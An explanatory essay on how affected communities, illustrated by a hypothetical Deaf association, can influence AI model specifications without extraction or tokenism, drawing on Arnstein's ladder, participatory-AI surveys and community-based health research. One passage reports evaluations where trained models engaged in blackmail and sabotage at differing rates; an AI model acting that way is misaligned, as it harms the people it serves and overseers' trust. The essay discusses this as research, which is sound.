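# How Affected Communities Can Help Write the Rules for AI Models Without Extraction or Tokenism

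## Model specifications, affected communities and what can go wrong

A model specification is a written account of how an AI model should behave, produced by the developer, the company or laboratory that trains the model. The developer uses it to train the model and later to check whether the model behaves as intended. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a specification called the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution, the term in AI for a specification written as principles or explanations and used to train a model. Very few people write these documents, as Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Claude's constitution, acknowledged in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. The documents affect many more people, including some who never use a chatbot. Both companies have at times asked members of the public what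 the documents should contain, which raises the question of what those people can change and what they receive in return.

### What the documents contain

In Carlsmith's minimal definition, a constitution describes the values and behaviour that someone intends for an AI system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names human readers as the main audience. It separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, from defaults, which apply until someone instructs the model otherwise. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, regrouped the guidance around five underlying values. Anthropic, by contrast, writes primarily for the model. In January 2026 it replaced a list of standalone principles with long explanations of its reasons, and kept firm rules for a few high-stakes matters such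 as help with biological weapons.

Most of what a community might want to say about its own portrayal would probably end up in the defaults or the explanations. This gives the community less influence than it seems to, because a business using the model in its product can often instruct it not to follow a default.

Suppose a developer asks a national association of Deaf people how its chatbot should talk about cochlear implants, the electronic devices that surgeons place in the inner ear to give some deaf people access to sound. (By convention, the capital D marks people who sign and identify with Deaf culture.) Many Deaf people regard themselves as a linguistic minority and object to descriptions of deafness as a defect to be repaired. Other deaf people choose implants and are glad they did, and some of them also sign. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and a parent may well ask a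 chatbot about implants in the week after the diagnosis. Under the developer's draft principle, the chatbot should give accurate medical information and refer the parent to a specialist. The association wants to add a second principle, that answers should present signed languages as full languages and a signing life as one that a family can reasonably choose.

### From text to behaviour

A language model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to follow either principle. Developers create that tendency by comparing possible responses and training the model to produce ones like the better ones.

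In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make the comparison. *Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo, 2025) traces the method through InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Forty contractors wrote sample answers, scored the model's own answers from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for faults such as denigrating a protected class. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their scores, and OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model rated highly. OpenAI had screened the contractors for their ability to spot sensitive content, and according to Schwerzmann and Campolo, the contractors also had to share the researchers' judgements. A rater chosen this way, given two kind and accurate answers to the hearing parent, might see nothing wrong with the one that mentions signing only as a fallback if the implant fails.

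In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model to make many of the comparisons. They first had a model draft a response to a harmful request, critique the draft under a principle drawn at random from a short list, and revise it. They then trained the model on the revisions. The trained model produced pairs of responses, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better under a given principle. Many thousands of these choices trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for further training. The whole process used only about ten principles. In the constructed case, the judging model would receive the parent's question, two candidate answers and the association's sentence. If it picked the answer that treats signing as a real option, training would make such answers more likely.

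*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. An outside association can read a sentence, object to it and propose another, but it can do very little with tens of thousands of private ratings.

Developers have since found more uses for the text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the wording of safety specifications and training them to reason about it before they answer. At Anthropic, Claude writes training conversations and ranks responses using the constitution as a guide. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure, in which Claude drafted replies to users with ethical dilemmas and then rewrote each reply with the relevant section of the constitution in view. In tests involving things like blackmail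 and sabotage, a model trained on replies that had not been rewritten misbehaved at a rate of 19 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a model trained on the rewritten ones. This is good evidence that training on a constitution can greatly change a model's conduct, but much weaker evidence that it determines how the model talks about a small group of people.

Adopting a sentence also leaves open how much it counts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution into 329 separate criteria, had language models score responses on the criteria relevant to their experiments, and used a weighted sum of the scores as the reward:

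R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a response's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, without changing the wording of the constitution. All three models they trained shifted towards conservative answers, even on topics absent from the training.

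In an invented example, answer A scores 9 for medical information and 2 for its treatment of signing, while answer B scores 8 on both. Medical information has a weight of 1. If the association's criterion has a weight of 0.1, A wins by 9.2 to 8.8, and training favours the answer the association objected to. At a weight of 0.5, B wins by 12 to 10. In both cases, the association could see its sentence in the published document without knowing which weight the developer had used.

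A rule's effect also depends on how the model interprets it. Carlsmith observes that when Claude generates training data from the constitution, a word like "ethical" in some sense means whatever Claude takes it to mean, and that the training data and some of the techniques are not public. The same would apply to "reasonably choose" in the association's sentence. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and can never cover every situation. A community that wants to affect what a chatbot tells people therefore has an interest in the weights, the examples and the tests as well as the text.

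### Users, the public and affected communities

A developer that wants outside views can most easily turn to its users, who are already on the platform and know when an answer was useless. But in the constructed case, the user is a hearing parent, and the person whose life the answer may alter is an infant. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), separates "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from others whose interests it should consider, such as third parties in a conversation. Care is one of the five values in OpenAI's revised document, and it covers attention to the circumstances of those affected, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). Under both documents, the model has to estimate what those people's interests are, which doesn't require anyone to ask them.

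A representative public is a sample that matches a whole population on traits such as age, sex and region. It can show what the population as a whole would accept, which users cannot because they select themselves, but it serves small groups badly. If a community makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain one member on average and none at all about 37 per cent of the time. Even if the sample included five members, the other 995 people could outvote them. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, point out that views of what is harmful or respectful vary systematically with social position. They argue that removing this variation from a text means selecting a subset of the people and calling the result consensus.

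An affected community is a group with a shared identity, situation or institution whose members a model's behaviour can help or harm, whether or not they use it. Deaf signers share an identity, parents of newly diagnosed children share a situation, and the staff and pupils of a school for the deaf share an institution. A woman might belong to an affected community, use the model and be selected for a random sample. As a user, she can complain about an answer she received. In a sample of a thousand people, she has one of a thousand votes. Through her community's association, she can put forward a position that she and other members have already debated, perhaps for years.

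Deciding who belongs to the community is harder. The association does not speak for every deaf person, and adults who lost their hearing late in life or grew up with implants may disagree with it sharply. Hearing parents also have a stake. If the developer alone decides whom to invite, it shapes the result before discussion begins. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs a participatory procedure makes value judgements that a democratic process may not have authorised.

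### Two separate faults

Elicitation is any method of drawing out what people value, such as a survey, a vote or a facilitated discussion. It can go wrong through extraction or tokenism. Extraction is taking knowledge, time or testimony from a community for others' gain, without giving the community a fair return or continuing control. Tokenism is consulting people without giving them any power over the result. Critics often make both complaints about the same exercise, and the two are easy to confuse.

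Suppose the developer pays twenty members of the association well, hires interpreters they trust, and leaves the recordings in the association's hands. The developer then publishes its original draft unchanged. Nobody has exploited the panel, but it has had no effect, and a larger fee would not change that.

Now suppose the developer agrees in advance to adopt whatever principle the association approves, and does so. The members gave up their evenings without pay, and several described childhood operations they had never discussed in public. The developer keeps the recordings, trains later models on them and sells the improved chatbot to hearing clinics. This is still extraction, even though the association got the principle it wanted. The members need payment or a share in the product, and a say over what happens to the recordings, which more votes on the principle would not give them.

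Beltoft and colleagues take the idea of tokenism from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, but they don't think a process is illegitimate just because it seeks input with no obligation to act on it, as long as its designers say plainly what kind of process it is. This seems right, since openness lets the association judge whether taking part is worth its members' time, but it gives them no more power over the text.

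The hypothetical case has other weak points, several of which arise before the first meeting. The developer chose the topic, but the association might have asked about hospitals that use chatbots in place of interpreters, or about signed videos that developers collect for training. A promise to listen also doesn't settle who decides between the two draft principles if the developer's medical advisers dislike the association's wording. Any gains from a better chatbot go to the developer unless the parties agree otherwise. The association may also want no part in the project. A community can withhold participation, knowledge or consent as a position in its own right, but this refusal has little force if the developer can approach a more agreeable group the next day.

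### Why ask communities at all

One reason to involve affected communities is that they may recognise harms that raters miss. A Deaf adult who learned to sign late may recognise, in an answer that a rater found kind, the advice her own parents received, and she can explain how it harmed her. Without such input, training can preserve the rater's mistake. In experiments with gender-biased preference labels, Gaebler and colleagues found that standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Personal experience is useful evidence of how advice affects people, but it reveals little about surgical success rates, and people with bad memories of implants may be more likely than others to join a Deaf association.

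Legitimacy is a separate reason to involve affected communities, and it would hold even if the developer already knew about every harm. Schwerzmann and Campolo object that the language of alignment turns the political question of who may decide what behaviour is desirable into a technical one. Beltoft and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) instead bases legitimacy on authorship by the political community, through rules that a public body adopts openly, publishes with reasons and can amend. It says that constitutions "read as ceremony" without the right conditions.

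These standards can conflict. A national vote might satisfy the demand for public authorship and still impose on Deaf people a description of themselves that hardly any of them accept. Carlsmith thinks elected governments express the democratic will far better than a focus group does, though he adds that even a fully functioning American democracy would leave out most of the people affected around the world. His argument counts against any small panel that claims to speak for the public, but much less against an association that claims to speak for its own members about their own lives.

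Self-determination is a community's claim to govern what is properly its own, and it does not depend on whether the community's advice is useful or the public approves. How far the claim extends in the constructed case is open to dispute. The association seems to have a strong claim over how Deaf people and their languages are described and how its members' testimony is used, but a weak one over the medical facts. The decision about the child belongs to a family that may want nothing to do with the association. If the developer only needed to learn about harms, it could hire two or three Deaf consultants and pay them properly. But if it accepts that the association has a right to govern some of these matters, it has to negotiate with the association's own representatives, who may turn the project down.

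## How to tell influence from token consultation

A developer that held one meeting with a Deaf association can truthfully say it consulted Deaf people, even if it ignored their answers. American city governments made similar claims in the 1960s, when federal programmes against poverty and urban decay called on them to involve residents. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of these programmes, Model Cities, wanted a way to tell whether residents had actually influenced decisions.

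### Arnstein's eight rungs

In *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Arnstein defined participation as citizen power, a redistribution that lets excluded people help decide goals, budgets and who receives contracts. She sorted the practices she had seen into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result.

| Rung | What happens | One of Arnstein's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on committees to win their support | Residents sign up for a $2 million-a-year service centre, unaware that it will only refer them to the old agencies |
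| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the residents as the problem | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and a local board invites him to child-care sessions |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain, and residents cannot negotiate | In Providence, residents accept four playgrounds for white families and two for black families after a technical talk on costs |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | In New Haven, 300 residents vote by show of hands on a plan they had no part in writing |
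| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials keep the right to decide | Most Model Cities agencies set up residents' advisory committees |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | In Philadelphia, a residents' council holds five of eleven seats and reviews every plan before the city council sees it |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto | In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation later wins eleven of 21 seats and most of the planning grant |
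| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme, and outsiders must negotiate changes | In Harlem, a community board manages a metal foundry |

Arnstein called rungs 1 and 2 non-participation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism and rungs 6 to 8 citizen power. She counted consultation as tokenism because, on its own, it "offers no assurance" that anyone will take people's answers into account.

She thought asking residents could help. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. That was a good outcome, but it depended on the planners' willingness to listen, and a rung describes only what residents can count on.

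Arnstein also distrusted the answers consultation produces. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds above all. Most had answered without knowing what else was possible, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option. A developer that asks Deaf people to choose between two sentences about implants runs the same risk.

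Arnstein knew the ladder was crude. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither residents nor officials formed a single bloc. She also left out the obstacles to climbing it, such as officials' racism and the difficulty of organising a group that represents a poor neighbourhood and answers to it.

### The dispute over power

The main objection to the ladder is that it measures only power. In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, Tritter and McCallum (2006) studied health services in five countries and argued that this focus neglects the process of involvement and the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring to it. They added that taking part may itself be the goal for some patients.

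In *Dare we jump off Arnstein's ladder?*, Collins and Ison (2006) criticize the ladder based on research in European water catchments, where no single group could say with confidence what the problem was. The ladder implies that the problem stays fixed while citizens' power over it varies, but in their experience, people work out what the problem is by taking part. They also object to treating citizen control as the goal, because a process that stops lower down then looks like a failure even if everyone involved is content with it. They would replace the ladder with "social learning", in which the parties question their assumptions together and then act together.

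Varwell (2022), in *A Literature Review of Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, reviewed 69 works from planning, housing, health, schools and universities, and defended the ladder as a starting point. Varwell points out that citizens on the top three rungs arguably help frame the problem. Varwell adds that Collins and Ison, in a later version of their argument, do not explain why a partnership could not include many parties, and do not recognise that social learning could happen within one. Varwell is openly sympathetic to Arnstein's politics, but these replies seem right.

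Carpentier (2016), in *Beyond the Ladder of Participation*, offers a more basic defence by defining participation politically. On this definition, people participate to the extent that power over a decision becomes more equal. If participation just meant taking part in something, visiting a museum would count. Carpentier instead calls being present "access" and being in contact "interaction". He also separates how much participation there is from how much there should be.

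That separation answers much of the objection. The critics are right that the top rung isn't always the best one. The Deaf association, for example, has no good claim to control what a chatbot says about surgical success rates. But social learning only works if every party can help redefine the problem, and a developer that alone controls the training data, the model weights and the release date can ignore whatever the group has learned. An outsider reading the developer's report therefore still needs to know who had power. However, a single ladder hides the fact that a group can stand on different rungs for different decisions. It might approve the wording of a principle, for instance, but have no say over how much weight the principle gets.

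### How AI researchers adapted the idea

The residents Arnstein wrote about usually knew they were being asked to participate. In AI, many people contribute without knowing it, as Sloane, Moss and colleagues pointed out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They call this participation as work, which includes labelling images for a few cents, writing the Wikipedia articles that developers use to train language models, and sorting photographs to prove to a website that one is human. Much of this work happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

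Participation as consultation is a short project in which designers ask for views at chosen moments, while participation as justice is a long partnership built on mutual benefit. Organisations face the charge of "participation-washing" when they use the language of partnership for something much less. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to efforts that are mislabelled or weak, or that use participants' voices for aims already fixed.

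Sloane and colleagues trace part of the problem to scale. A company may consult people early on in one setting, then sell the product in many others, where it expects to grow without paying for more consultation. A model specification is an extreme case, since the same text can govern conversations in dozens of countries with different signed languages and health systems. Sloane and colleagues also doubt, based on theory and examples, that a company can make genuinely just machine-learning products at all. Even if they are right, that doesn't help an association choose between a bad offer and a better one.

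Birhane and colleagues sort participation by its purpose. Some participation improves a technical component, as when people label data. Some improves the design process, through focus groups or user studies within limits the designers set. In the third kind, which they call collective exploration, a community sets the agenda according to its own needs and can discard the project altogether. The seven authors, six of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, say this kind is rare in AI, where researchers prize efficiency and performance.

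One of their cases shows why control and benefit should be judged separately. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised their own research on machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, chose their own roles and produced 46 benchmarks, which are standard tests of translation quality. Arnstein would probably have put this near the top of her ladder. Yet Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could take the results and profit from them, with little return to the languages' speakers.

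Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reduced the ladder to four modes. Applied to a model specification, their scheme would look roughly like this:

- A developer *consults* people when it asks them to rank its draft principles.
- It *includes* them when they discuss options that it has set.
- It *collaborates* with them when they write candidate principles themselves.
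- Participants *own* the process when they decide both how it runs and what comes out of it.

Delgado and colleagues assess the mode of participation separately for why participation happens, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form, so a project can score differently on each. They also say that ownership need not be the aim of every project, which drops the assumption Collins and Ison disliked in the ladder.

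### What surveys of practice found

Delgado and colleagues searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences and found 80 papers that reported participatory design of an AI system. Two of them coded each paper against the framework. In 74 projects, the leaders had picked the participants. Sixty-eight projects drew out preferences or values through methods such as interviews, surveys and role play, and 57 of those engaged people only once. Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose in just eight projects, and eight projects allowed input on the model itself, such as which features it used or what it optimised.

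No project in the sample let participants rule out AI. But the search was for papers about designing AI systems, so it would probably have missed any project where the community persuaded the researchers not to build one.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote these papers, out of 23 they approached. The interviewees mostly wanted to do more and blamed deadlines, budgets and company targets. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, and that two hours was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, at least when the exercise takes from people without giving anything back or replaces something more meaningful.

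The study also found that teams often used stand-ins, such as teachers playing the part of children. Some teams trained a model on people's choices and let it vote in those people's place. One interviewee who had tried this noticed that many participants' priorities had changed a great deal by the end of the exercise, so the model was being fitted to preferences that were still changing.

A more recent survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks far more encouraging. It combined 95 projects from an earlier review with cases from new searches, and coded 131 projects from public documents. Of these, 39 were community-led, 26 were co-design projects and 22 involved participatory governance, while only six were public consultations.

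Mushkani's collection does not show that practice has improved since 2023. It includes a project only if documents showed some way for participants to influence decisions, a rule that would probably have excluded many of the projects in the earlier sample. The documents also don't establish that these mechanisms changed anything, only that they existed. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe.

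Both surveys found that only about one project in ten, or fewer, involved people at the stage where a model acquires its behaviour, and the difference in their selection rules makes this agreement more convincing. Mushkani found participation in defining the problem in 85 projects, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in nine. Delgado and colleagues had found input on the model in eight of 80. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, borrow the term "participatory ceiling" for the barrier that keeps the public from genuinely shaping AI. For a model specification, that barrier would lie somewhere between writing the published text and setting the reward that trains the model.

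In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) present a scoping review, which maps what a literature contains. It covers articles on AI and social justice from leading human–computer interaction conferences and journals. They wanted to learn from good examples, so their selection cannot show how common such examples are. Their lessons concern researchers' roles, researchers' partnerships with communities, and design artefacts such as prototypes. They consider the artefacts essential but not central.

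They also state that most participatory AI is performative, but they rely on earlier work for this claim, including that of Delgado and of Sloane, so it should not count as a further finding. Their explanation is still useful. Working with a community takes longer than the pace of AI development allows, and it produces local knowledge, while developers want general-purpose models that work everywhere.

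### Five questions to ask of any exercise

These researchers disagree about how many levels there are and what to call them, but they repeatedly consider a few facts about what participants could do. Five questions cover most of these facts.

1. *Could participants change the question?* The mothers who asked for playgrounds never had the chance. Birhane and colleagues would also ask whether participants could challenge the existence of the product.
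2. *Could they see what became of their input?* Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues cite work by Corbett and colleagues, who applied Arnstein's ladder to AI. It counts participation as tokenism when designers settle their goals beforehand and nothing holds them to account for using what they hear. A summary of "themes" does not answer this question. Participants need to be able to trace a particular proposal to its adoption or rejection, with the reason.
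3. *Could they overturn a decision?* Philadelphia's residents could hold back a plan until the city had settled its differences with them. A right to comment on the plan would not have been enough.
4. *Did they gain from the result?* A fee pays for an evening. A community may also have a claim on the value of what it contributed, as the speakers of African languages might.
5. *Could they leave?* Birhane and colleagues ask whether people could refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities. For testimony, leaving also means taking the recordings away.

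Adding up the answers would be misleading, because a generous fee does not make up for having no power. The question about overturning decisions comes closest to Arnstein's line between tokenism and power. Being able to change the question under discussion determines how much that power matters, and tracing their input lets participants check that they have it. The question about gain mainly tests for extraction. The question about leaving is relevant to both tokenism and extraction, because a group that cannot withdraw has little to bargain with and may lose control of what it gave.

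Participants as well as the developer should answer, and their answers should be about a specific decision. A developer whose exercise fails the test may still have been honest, if it said in advance that it promised nothing.

A group handpicked by the developer could pass on all five counts without representing the affected community. Federal officials found in 1968 that the residents involved in Model Cities tended to be upwardly mobile workers, whose agreement probably did not reflect the views of the unemployed or the very poor. Anyone using the test should therefore first ask who chose the participants and whom they answer to.

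### Two designs for the Deaf association

Suppose the developer finishes its draft and then invites fifteen members of the association to a two-hour workshop. It hires good interpreters and pays each participant $300. The members rate three wordings of a sentence about signing. One member asks about hospitals that use chatbots in place of interpreters, and the facilitator records the question as out of scope. Two months later, the developer publishes a report that thanks the association by name and lists the themes discussed.

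The members were paid, but they could not change the question. They cannot tell from the report what happened to any particular remark, and they cannot reverse the developer's choice. Anyone could have left, but the recording would have been kept. This is consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. If the developer likes the members' favourite wording and adopts it, the members have influenced the text, much as Denver's residents influenced the planners, and the developer may fairly say so. But they would have had no recourse if the developer had preferred another wording.

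In a better design, the developer and the association agree on terms before anyone drafts a principle, as community-based participatory research requires. The association chooses its own delegates, including some who both sign and use implants, and it puts the hospital chatbots on the agenda. A panel with equal numbers from each side decides how the specification describes Deaf people and signed languages, and a mediator whom both sides accept handles deadlocks. The developer's medical advisers remain responsible for the medical facts. The developer logs every proposal, what happened to it and why, and the weight of any criterion that came out of it. After training, the panel asks the model an agreed set of parents' questions.

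Here the association can change the question, overturn the wording, and trace its input to the model's answers. Its power over the model's behaviour is less certain, because a developer is unlikely to delay a whole model for one association. The agreement might instead require the developer to correct failed answers within a fixed time. The association's members are paid, and the developer funds interpreter training that the association requested. If the association leaves, it takes its name and recordings with it, though the developer cannot easily remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

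This is a partnership in Arnstein's sense, which is well short of citizen control but not token. It is also slow and expensive, and it requires the developer to give something up. About fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power with residents. According to Arnstein, in all but one of those, residents won that power through angry demands rather than being offered it by the city. Philadelphia's residents got their seats by threatening to protest against an application that the city wanted them to endorse. The Deaf association has similar leverage because the developer would like to print its name in the report.

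## Agreeing terms before values are discussed

Some health researchers offer communities a partnership before any protest. Their approach, called community-based participatory research (CBPR), gives the community shared control of a study, from choosing the question to using the results. Researchers have practised CBPR for decades, so a developer that wants to negotiate with an affected community can learn from their record.

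CBPR grew partly out of distrust, which Ortiz, Nash and colleagues (2020), in *Partnerships, Processes, and Outcomes*, link to past abuses in communities of colour, where researchers often kept the data and did not consider how the community would benefit. They also trace CBPR to Arnstein's ladder and to the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. *Community-based Participatory Research: Necessary Next Steps* (2007) adds the psychologist Kurt Lewin and a cycle of acting, reflecting and learning from experience.

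Barbara Israel and three colleagues at the University of Michigan set out eight principles in a 1998 article, which UC ANR's *Introduction to Community-Based Research* reproduces with a summary. In outline, CBPR:

1. treats a community as people with a shared identity, who may or may not live in one place;
2. builds on the skills, networks and institutions the community already has;
3. gives all partners a share of control in every phase of the research;
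4. ties knowledge to action that benefits everyone involved;
5. has researchers and community members learn from each other, with attention to inequalities between and among them;
6. repeats its steps, from defining the problem to acting on results, as the partners learn more;
7. treats health as well-being, with social and economic causes as well as biological ones;
8. returns the findings to all partners in clear and respectful language.

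Only the seventh principle is specific to health. Israel and colleagues describe the principles as goals that a project can meet to varying degrees, and they question whether partners need to share every task. For example, community members could learn to analyse data, but their limited time might be better used interpreting the results. Similarly, the Deaf association could leave the reward model to the engineers and spend its evenings reading the chatbot's answers.

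*Community-Based Participatory Research: Lessons Learned* (2005) gives a later list of nine principles and advises each partnership to decide on its own. One of the nine is a long-term commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their specifications in 2026, so an agreement that covered only one version could soon be out of date.

### What a partnership consists of

The partners begin by choosing the question together. In an essay on participation in AI, Bondre describes a project in Danish job-placement services where data scientists assumed they would build algorithms to profile individual job seekers. The caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how the service was organised. A better algorithm would not have fixed those contradictions, and a team that consulted the caseworkers only about the algorithm's design might never have learned of them.

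Many projects also set up a community advisory board, where community members review the study's plans, explain the study locally and raise concerns. Members may come from neighbourhood and religious organisations, health centres or patient groups, according to *No research about us, without us* (2026). The US National Institutes of Health has required boards for HIV clinical trials since 1987. Zhao, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Forming and implementing community advisory boards in low- and middle-income countries*, found descriptions of 88 boards in 26 countries. Some boards dealt with consent forms too legalistic for participants to follow, and one helped people in a South African study of schizophrenia decide whether to share their genetic data.

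These changes are useful, but a board that can only advise is still on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, placation. Studies with boards do tend to involve communities earlier. In *Decolonization in sexual and reproductive health research methods* (2024), 16 of 35 studies had a board, and those studies were on average 20 per cent more likely to include community members at every stage. The boards may not be the cause, since researchers who want to involve a community are also more likely to set one up.

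A written agreement can set out how a partnership will work. Israel and colleagues recommend that partners decide together how they will make decisions, by consensus or majority vote, and which decisions the rule covers, such as the budget. They warn that phrases like "ownership of data" can mean different things to different partners. Members of a maternal and infant health project in Boston wrote a memorandum to settle what they meant by "equal partnership".

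Some communities also review the ethics of research themselves. A university's ethics committee mainly considers risks to individual participants, whereas a tribal health board can ask whether a study would shame or divide the whole tribe. Harm to a whole group may well be the main kind of harm a model specification can cause. For example, an answer that describes deafness as a defect harms deaf people as a group rather than any particular participant in the developer's workshop.

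Finally, the partners share the findings. Under the eighth principle, researchers consult participants before publishing, credit them and, where appropriate, write with them. Practice often falls short. *A scoping review key elements and effects of cardiovascular disease management programs* (2023) found that community partners rarely helped to interpret results or report them to residents in the heart-disease programmes it covered. Control over transcripts, recordings and votes needs separate terms, because a community can help write the final report and still lose control of this material.

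### What the health research found

The largest of these reviews to pool results covers community engagement, which is broader than CBPR. In *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*, O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues (2015) combined 131 controlled studies of programmes on topics such as smoking, breastfeeding and diet. On average, health behaviours improved by 0.33 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.40). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in an engaged programme did better than about 63 per cent of the comparison group. For results such as weight and cholesterol, the improvement was 0.16 standard deviations, so the average person did better than about 56 per cent.

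Most of the studies compared a programme that used community engagement with usual care, another programme or nothing, so the programme itself, rather than the engagement, might explain the benefit. Only 13 isolated the effect of engagement, for instance by comparing peers with other staff teaching the same healthy-eating material. Their average effect of 0.34 is encouraging, but they are few for such a wide field. Nearly half of all the studies had a high risk of bias, although their results did not differ significantly from those of the others. In the 20 studies that measured behaviour again later, the average effect was 0.09 (interval −0.23 to 0.34), so the benefit may fade.

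The review also offers little evidence that more community control brings better health. The effect was 0.31 where communities had identified the need themselves, 0.32 where they collaborated on the design and 0.25 where professionals only consulted them. It was highest, at 0.47, where community members simply delivered the programme. These differences were not statistically significant, and O'Mara-Eves and colleagues suspect that the programmes delivered by community members did well because they were smaller and more personal.

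*Community-led strategies for communicable disease prevention and management* (Indravudh, McGee and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria, including only trials that randomly assigned whole communities and let them lead at least one stage of the work. The 16 trials showed that such programmes can improve health behaviours, but the evidence on illness and death was less conclusive. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, village committees chose and ran their own water and sanitation projects, so the trial scored 14 out of 16 for participation. The villages got better facilities, but their children had diarrhoea symptoms about as often as children elsewhere.

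Smaller reviews report almost uniform success, which is harder to believe. All six randomised trials in the heart-disease review reported positive results, as did 19 of the 21 studies of Pacific populations in *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions* (2025). Seven of the 11 Pacific studies that measured health directly did not assign people at random. *Use of community engagement interventions to improve child immunisation* (2022) drew on 61 studies and found "quite limited" evidence on programmes that gave communities autonomy in carrying them out.

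Evidence on the terms of a partnership comes mostly from surveys. Ortiz and colleagues examined 100 reviews and found only one meta-analysis of what makes partnering succeed. Oetzel, Wallerstein and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Participatory Health Research*, surveyed 200 federally funded CBPR projects in the United States. Where a tribal government or health board had given final approval, the community received a larger share of the project's resources. Community involvement in the research was higher where the community received a larger share and where partners controlled resources jointly. *Exploring theoretical mechanisms of community-engaged research* (2022) also identified formal governance as a key driver of success. These are correlations, and in Oetzel's survey the partners rated their own results. A tribe's bargaining power may also explain both its right to final approval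 and its larger share of the money.

One of Oetzel's case studies shows how a partnership can change wording. University researchers in San Francisco wanted to increase colorectal cancer screening among Chinese immigrants, and they gave a subcontract to a respected community coalition. A team of Chinese speakers reviewed every picture and phrase. In its flip chart, the team responded to a common belief about the disease by praising people for looking after their health and suggesting they combine Chinese and Western approaches, rather than telling them their remedy was useless. The trial raised both knowledge and screening. The Deaf association similarly wants accurate medical advice that doesn't treat its members' lives as a mistake.

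### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

None of these reviews tested a model specification, so their findings may not carry over to one. The largest average effect came from programmes that community members delivered in person, but a chatbot delivers its own advice. Health researchers and residents also mostly agree on what counts as success, such as a vaccinated child, whereas the association and a surgeon may disagree about whether the same answer to a parent is good.

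Scale is another difference. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) argues that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale to taking part in the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and concentrates instead on systems built on top of them. This is probably right about computing power and data, but an association can negotiate a sentence in a model's rules or grade answers without a data centre. To find out whether the sentence had any effect, it needs the developer's cooperation.

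A developer could test whether partnership improves a model's advice. It could train one version of the model on the developer's own draft and another on a jointly written text, then ask hearing parents and Deaf adults to rate the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the second version's answers were rated no better, that would weaken the claim that partnership improves advice, but not the association's claim to self-determination.

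### Terms for a model specification

The association would do better to call the meeting itself and invite the developer, because whoever convenes the talks usually picks the guests and the topic. The developer is the obvious convener, since it knows when it will revise the text and can act on the outcome, but these are also reasons not to let it control the guest list and topic as well. Communities without an established organisation may need a university or charity to convene instead. That body needs the community's trust and may not have it. A researcher quoted in *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) said that researchers are "always working in the wake of" what their university has done to a community.

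The developer should pay, since it wants the input and has the money, but the agreement should limit the influence it gains by paying. Israel and colleagues report frequent conflicts over who holds the funds, how partners divide them and what happens when a funder cuts the budget. Universities' reimbursement systems can be so slow that community partners find them disrespectful. A developer could avoid much of this by paying an agreed sum into the association's account before the first meeting, whether or not the association later approves the text. The sum has to cover the delegates' fees and the staff who organise meetings and report back to members.

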